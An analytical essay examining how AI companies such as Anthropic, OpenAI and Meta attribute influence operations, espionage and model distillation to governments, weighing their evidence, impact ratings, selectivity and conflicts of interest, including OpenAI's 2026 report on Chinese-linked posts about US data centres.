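In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced charges against members of Russian military intelligence, two of whom had allegedly written parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. No court has tested those charges. If they are right, Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya pointed to its real source, and anyone who had blamed North Korea had been wrong for more than two and a half years. Talos had warned that every wrong attribution "gives adversaries something to hide behind".

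Planting a false clue in a chatbot conversation takes much less skill, because a user can just claim to work for someone else. Keeping up the claim through weeks of real work would be harder. That is one reason to trust the attribution of the Iranian propaganda offices more than an attribution that depends on a single remark. In the Iranian case, documents and public records also matched what the users had said.

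### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report deals with some of the complaints. It gives indicators, such as web domains and server addresses, for many of its cases. In the Russian espionage case, GTG-20006, Anthropic named the malware and described more than 20 targeted organisations, most in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers were particularly interested in drone makers. Anthropic also pointed to a Microsoft report from July on the same method of reaching targets through hotel WiFi. Other companies can compare their own records with both accounts.

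Anthropic also worded the attribution in this case more carefully. It openly relied on public reporting about the Russian intelligence group Midnight Blizzard, so readers know where to look for the rest of the evidence. Microsoft's July report supports the claim that the hotel attacks happened, but it would support the link to Russian intelligence only if Microsoft reached that conclusion from its own evidence.

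In the report, Anthropic also calls the November 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This may just be a looser phrase for the same judgment it made earlier. If Anthropic has become less sure, it has not said so or explained why.

One growing problem is that technical skill no longer shows who is behind an operation. Anthropic has warned about this but does not always follow its own warning. In a case about Chinese research on microwave weapons, it credited the user with "state-grade tradecraft", based on the "breadth and sophistication" of the research. The user had compiled long reports from public databases, which is the kind of work that AI makes easier. Anthropic had better evidence in the same case. The user claimed to edit an internal defence publication and was drafting briefings for senior officials.

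Stolen API keys also make attribution less reliable. An API key is a code that lets a program use an AI model and charges the cost to the key's owner. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, and a criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic notes that this helps hide attackers, because their activity appears under the owner's name. Resellers make attribution harder too, since one account may serve a dozen unrelated customers. Account records are normally among the better evidence for an attribution, but in these cases they would lead an investigator to the wrong person. Anthropic noticed the theft in the cases it published, but it can't know how many others it missed.

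The hardest case to classify is GTG-10007, which Anthropic describes as "a sustained espionage operation" by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, China. Two were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, scouted the networks of foreign governments and automatically collected American military documents and other material that would interest Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic found that the group's hands-on intrusions were "exclusively" against victims in China, among them an education company and a retailer.

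A Chinese spy agency would have little obvious reason to break into a Chinese shop. The students may have been practising, building a portfolio for job interviews or stealing data to sell. They may also have been collecting foreign material for a client, since Anthropic says they took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not explain how that theft fits with the exclusively Chinese victims, though automated tools may have carried it out without a person at the keyboard. It names no client and lists no indicators for the case. The evidence supports "hackers in China" well, but "espionage" suggests a government customer, and nobody has identified one.

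### Claims about impact

Outsiders struggle to check companies' judgments of how far an influence operation spread, as well as their attributions. Anthropic makes these judgments using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The lowest of its six categories covers content that stays within one community on one platform, while the highest ones require broad public attention or an effect on policy. Anthropic calls the scale "widely accepted by industry researchers", but independent checks of the companies' ratings are hard to find.

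In September 2026 Anthropic put most of its cases in the lower half of the scale. It placed a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts in Category One. It placed the French advertising agency's network of fake news sites in Category Two because it saw no sign that the network had spread beyond its own sites and accounts. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, mainly because a radio station broadcast its content every day.

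The scale measures how far content travelled, not whether anyone believed it. A daily radio broadcast surely reached more people than the French agency's articles, but the rating doesn't measure whether listeners changed their minds about France or Russia. The scale is also a poor fit for some operations. The operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, where persuading a few diplomats could matter more than a million views. Anthropic's overview mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, Anthropic could not confirm that any testimony had reached its intended audience.

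The ratings are not quite consistent either. Anthropic put the fake news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The French network was also on more than one platform but got a lower rating. Anthropic could not identify all the channels in Bangladesh, so some may have belonged to other people, but a reader comparing the two ratings would not know that.

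Figures from the operators are even less reliable. In Malaysia, a Turkish company's software counted millions of views and likes that its fake accounts had supposedly generated for a senior official, but Anthropic said it could not verify them. Thomas Rid's work on the Doppelganger files suggests the same caution, since contractors have reason to impress their clients. Anthropic's general finding that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement is more modest and easier to believe.

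### Alternatives to naming a state in public

Companies could share their evidence only in private, and this can work well. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI warned it about an operator who kept coming back. Companies can also give trusted partners details they would never publish. But private sharing may not reach an exile whom the Chinese police are harassing, or most small organisations, because they are unlikely to have information-sharing agreements with OpenAI.

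A company can also name the operator without naming a government. Anthropic did this with S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor whose product profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic thought the customers were probably in the Gulf but named no government. Readers could compare its findings with a 2023 investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, which they matched, and a named company can respond. This approach is less useful when the operator is a government office.

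In the biology cases, Anthropic also withheld the countries, to protect the scientists involved. That is a good reason to withhold a lab's name but a weaker one to withhold its country, although in a small research field the country might be enough to identify the lab. Anthropic still concluded that the research was linked to "state actors of concern", so it accused governments without naming them, which leaves them unable to respond.

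An independent body could examine evidence that companies do not want to publish. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study that Microsoft paid for, proposed a permanent organisation, the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium (Sophos, 2017), to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings and evidence. Companies and other private experts could join, but governments could not, because they often make accusations for political reasons and keep their evidence secret. RAND considered existing organisations as models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (Internet Governance Project, *A Global Cyber-Attribution Organization*, 2017).

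Davis and colleagues argue that people believe an attribution when the evidence is strong and the investigators are skilled, have been right before and seem unbiased. The method should also be open and include independent review. Anthropic's November 2025 report fell short mainly on independent review, and an outside panel could have helped by reviewing what Klein could not disclose.

The plan has limits, some of which the study acknowledges. The body could not settle some cases without secret intelligence. To investigate misuse of AI models, it would also need access to users' conversations, including those of people who turned out to be innocent, and it would probably be slower than a company trying to warn targets quickly. Even if it confirmed that a government was responsible, it could not punish anyone, because RAND deliberately gave it no enforcement power. The Stimson Center (2025)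 similarly says that companies can help with the technical side of attribution, but only governments can impose sanctions.

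## The objection that naming is selective and serves the companies

Critics accuse American AI companies of naming rivals of the United States while sparing its partners. That pattern could be unfair even if every attribution were correct. Some critics also accuse the companies of naming China because fear of China helps them win the policies they want. The two charges need different evidence, since a company could choose its cases fairly and then use them to lobby, or overlook misuse by a friendly government without gaining anything from it.

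### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

In May 2024 OpenAI banned accounts in Israel that were producing web articles and social media comments, mostly about the war in Gaza. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) names the operator as STOIC, a political campaign firm. STOIC's fake accounts criticised the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and warned Canadians about "radical Islamists". *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta had caught the same operation, removed 510 Facebook accounts, banned STOIC and sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. Neither OpenAI nor Meta said who was paying STOIC.

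The New York Times did so a week later, linking the campaign to Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs. Its article, which Portside reposted, cited documents and four current and former members of the ministry. The posts had urged American lawmakers, particularly Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military. The Times reported that the ministry spent at least $2 million on the operation, according to CyberScoop. The ministry called the claims "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*.

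OpenAI and Meta probably could not have established the ministry's role by themselves. The Times needed insiders and documents to do so, and STOIC's staff had no reason to tell a chatbot who their client was. STOIC's output also suggested more than one client, because it praised an Israeli trade union federation and attacked India's ruling party. But the companies could have said that they did not know who had hired STOIC. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it said that it could not confirm which of the French advertising agency's customers had commissioned the articles.

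They could also have updated their accounts. OpenAI later republished the case study as a separate page but still mentioned no ministry. In the summary of its next quarterly report, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*, Meta promises an update on the Russian operation Doppelganger but does not mention STOIC. A company need not endorse a newspaper's finding when the accused ministry denies it, but it could tell readers that the finding exists. Meta does revise attributions. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, it announced that it had attributed a long-running operation called Endless Mayfly to an Iranian organisation, the International Union of Virtual Media.

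OpenAI named only the firm in the Israeli case, but in June 2026 it withheld a Chinese contractor's name and said its clients were likely provincial governments. The Chinese operators had uploaded work reports, which may explain the difference. But OpenAI did not say how it identified the clients, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard to both cases.

Companies often fail to identify the client when a hired firm does the work, whatever the firm's nationality. Anthropic named a technology company in Istanbul that sold an election manipulation platform for Malaysia, but did not name the buyer. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Israeli operation with more than 1,000 Instagram accounts that posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon and anti-Muslim messages in France, Britain and Australia. Meta thought the operation worked for several clients, but named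 neither the clients nor the firm.

This produces a bias even if nobody intends one. A government that uses its own staff for propaganda risks exposure whenever one of them mentions the office, while one that hires a firm may stay hidden. Israel has a large industry of such firms, which CyberScoop says gives state clients some deniability.

### Friendly governments that companies have named

The companies have publicly implicated at least one American partner, as well as the United States itself. In November 2022 Meta announced that it had removed a network of fake accounts, which it linked to people associated with the US military. Meta used nearly the same words the following year, when it tied Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. In both cases the wording leaves open who gave the orders.

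Meta has also exposed political parties in friendly countries. In 2024 it linked a network in Croatia, a NATO member, to people in the youth organisation of the HDZ, the governing party at the time. Franklin and colleagues wrote that most of the deceptive activity they had found around that year's European elections was domestic, although public debate had focused on foreign threats. In 2026 Meta removed a network that promoted support for Ukraine's military and traced it to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria.

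These examples come from Meta's social networks. Among the makers of AI models, the clearest counterexample is Anthropic's case against officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), an American partner. One user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" whose standing instructions described a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and drafted two speeches as testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, making sure that neither mentioned the UAE.

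Anthropic said with high confidence that UAE government officials were behind this misuse. The instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients, and the user paid for the social media network. A contractor hoping to impress those officials might have written the same instructions, so high confidence requires more evidence than Anthropic published. Anthropic named the UAE anyway, which seems inconsistent with a policy of not naming partners.

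### What a count of cases can show

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains nine influence cases, divided as follows by who it held responsible:

| Held responsible | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Russian state-directed operators or people producing content for Russian state media | 2 |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | 1 |
| UAE government officials | 1 |
| Commercial firms in France and Turkey | 2 |
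| An exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK | 1 |
| Domestic operators in Bangladesh and Kenya | 2 |

Anthropic linked four of the cases, fewer than half, to a government, but three of those four involved Russia or Iran. China does not appear in the table, though it features heavily in the chapters on surveillance and on copying AI models. Anthropic also described how the MEK, a group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. A company that only wanted to embarrass Tehran would have had reason to leave that case out.

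The totals depend on how Anthropic grouped the accounts. It combined three users at three Iranian institutions into one case, and four users producing Russian state media content into another. Counting users instead would give Russia five, Iran three and the UAE one. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were the most "notable and novel", so they are not a sample of all misuse.

Access rules distort the count further. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, Russia or Iran, and signs that someone is connecting from these countries can lead to an identity check. A propagandist in Tehran therefore breaks the rules by using the service at all, while one in Abu Dhabi may look like an ordinary customer. The rules could also lower the count for the three countries, because some users there will give up and others will hide their location well enough to escape notice.

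Which states companies name also depends on the tips they receive. In Anthropic's Central African case, the tip came from specialists who study the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and Meta found a fake Russian think tank through information from OpenAI. If more outside researchers study Russia than the UAE, companies will receive more leads about Russia. In its report on attempts to use its AI for hacking, Meta acknowledged the general problem, writing that what it observes "is shaped by where and how we look".

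Meta reports removing influence networks from 81 countries since 2017, including 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. That is a wider range than the accusation of selectivity suggests. But the figures don't show how many operations each government ran, and nobody has a complete list to compare them with.

Security firms have a similar problem. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared commercial threat reports with those of independent research centres. It found that firms neglected attacks on civil society organisations, which can rarely afford expensive protection, and argued that the firms' reporting "functions as much as advertising as intelligence". According to iGuRu (2020), 82 of 629 commercial reports discussed threats to civil society, and 22 made them the main subject.

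AI companies seem to have avoided that gap, since dissidents, exiles and minorities are among the main targets in the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the research gives a reason to ask which governments are missing from those reports. A company might hesitate to accuse a government that buys its products or allows it to build data centres, and a reader who sees only the published cases would not know.

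### The report on data centres

OpenAI's report of 10 June 2026 is the best test of the charge that companies name China for their own benefit. OpenAI needs data centres, and in a Gallup poll that spring, 71% of Americans opposed building them in their communities.

Some politicians and investors had already decided that China was behind the opposition. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blaming "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television investor backing a huge data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. O'Leary's claims implied that one of them, a nonprofit, had received millions, but NPR checked its tax records and found revenue of about $200,000, in line with its past decade. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI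 groups claim* reports that industry groups were also asking Congress to investigate, although they admitted they could not say how many posts came from China or its proxies. Some of their examples came from accounts in Poland, Bangladesh and Africa.

OpenAI had better evidence than any of this, but it supported a smaller claim. In the campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", users writing in Chinese asked ChatGPT for English comments and comic strips about electricity prices. Accounts that appeared to be fake posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories. The same users posed as Americans of various backgrounds and asked ChatGPT to write insults about Li Ying, the dissident whom the Chinese police had targeted. ChatGPT refused. The users' interest in Li makes a link to the Chinese state more likely than the comics alone would.

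The second group of accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to a network on X that was spreading false stories about stolen ChatGPT data. None of those stories appeared to have come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine and relied on public behaviour, such as accounts from both groups sharing the same post within hours. Outsiders could check that evidence more easily than most of what OpenAI publishes. But OpenAI was judging rumours that targeted it.

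OpenAI put the operation's impact in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that China was trying to interfere in an argument Americans were already having, and had not started it. An investigator working only to help OpenAI's lobbyists probably would not have volunteered that.

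The report's language is less restrained. OpenAI describes AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and part of a "democratic AI ecosystem", and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". This language suggests that opposing a data centre weakens America against China, which is a policy argument that benefits OpenAI and doesn't help anyone find fake accounts.

TechSpot objected that the accounts' main complaint had a basis in fact, citing Bloomberg's finding that electricity prices had risen by as much as 267% in areas near data centres. It added that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to portray opposition as a Chinese campaign. The posts could still be part of an influence operation, because the accounts hid who was posting. OpenAI acknowledged that the public already had these concerns, but residents who raise them under their own names now risk sounding like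 Chinese propagandists.

Supporters of the industry quickly went further than OpenAI had. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) describes the operators as working "on behalf of Beijing", although OpenAI had pointed to provincial clients for one group and could not identify the other's institution. Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026) calls China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the discussion. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, was more careful. In *China Exploits America's Open Society in AI Debates* (2026), he accepts that Americans have "legitimate questions about data centers" and mentions the lack of engagement, but still presents the case as an attempt by the Communist Party to divide the country.

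Independent researchers found little to support the larger claims. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that Chinese propaganda accounts were not talking much about American data centres, and that the people discussing them were "real people with real passions". He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw no need for China to make them.

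X later partly supported OpenAI's account. In August it said that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and that about 200 of them had posted on AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. That is about one account in a thousand, which makes data centres look like a minor interest. X's owner, Elon Musk, also depends on data centres for his AI business, so X, like OpenAI, had an interest in the matter. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports these figures under a headline that makes the campaign sound far more important than it looks from the figures. The same article cites a University of Pennsylvania poll in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since the spring.

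Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not blame China for public hostility to data centers. "Clearly, people hate data centers," he conceded that month, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) article of the same title.

### Regulation and Chinese competitors

Critics disagree about which policies the companies are seeking. After Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report, a US senator called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that helped shape them. LeCun thought they hoped to regulate open-source models out of existence. He had an interest of his own, since Meta gave away its Llama models.

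The linguist Emily Bender suspects that OpenAI wants less regulation. In a blog post reprinted by NEPC as *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, she argues that the company's stories about Chinese misuse support the familiar lobbying claim that American rules would help China win. She adds that the stories make OpenAI look like a defender and draw attention away from the harm its own product does. She also objects to a private company monitoring its users in the national interest without the warrants and elections that constrain a government.

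LeCun's charge has little to do with China, because a report about AI-run hacking would frighten legislators whoever the hackers were. Bender's charge does depend on China, and OpenAI's lobbying gives it some support. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals that contrasted democratic American AI with authoritarian Chinese AI and asked for relief from US states' AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI's threat reports use the same contrast, and it published the October 2025 report in the global affairs section of its website, where the proposals also appeared. The lobbying and the reports share a message, but this doesn't show that lobbyists chose the cases or changed the findings.

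Anthropic's conflict of interest is more direct when it accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says seven Chinese companies did this covertly and against its rules: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It also says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model.

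Here Anthropic is the accuser, the alleged victim and a competitor for the same customers. It argues that copied models lack its safeguards and that the Chinese companies probably broke privacy laws. Both claims would give buyers reasons to choose Claude, and they strengthen the case for restricting Chinese AI. The American security agencies that made similar accusations in September may have independent evidence, but if they relied on the accusing companies' records, their agreement adds little support. Moonshot could use its server logs to challenge the claim about Kimi.

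These accusations also concern companies rather than governments. Anthropic presented no evidence that Beijing ordered the copying. A count of "Chinese misuse" that combined Alibaba's engineers with the police officers who harass dissidents would make the Chinese state look responsible for both.

### What disclosing interests would add

A claim that benefits a company can still be true. O'Leary and OpenAI both stood to gain if Americans blamed China for opposition to data centres. O'Leary named local organisations without showing any link to China, while OpenAI could match text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X. Their shared interest is a reason to check both claims, but OpenAI had stronger evidence for its claim.

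Disclosure would make that checking easier. OpenAI reported that the second operation had targeted it, but did not mention in the report that it was building data centres. It could have briefly stated that fact, along with any lobbying it had done on data centres and tariffs. Anthropic could likewise disclose its interests when it accuses a competitor. To address the charge of selectivity, companies could say whether a government they name, or decline to name, is a customer or investor. They could also publish the number of investigations they closed without naming anyone, grouped by where the operators appeared to be.

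Those numbers would have to be broad enough to avoid exposing users or ongoing investigations, and a company would still be reporting on itself. Readers also could not use them to identify a client that investigators never found, as in the STOIC case. But if a company investigated many operations in friendly countries and published almost none, readers could at least see the gap and ask why.
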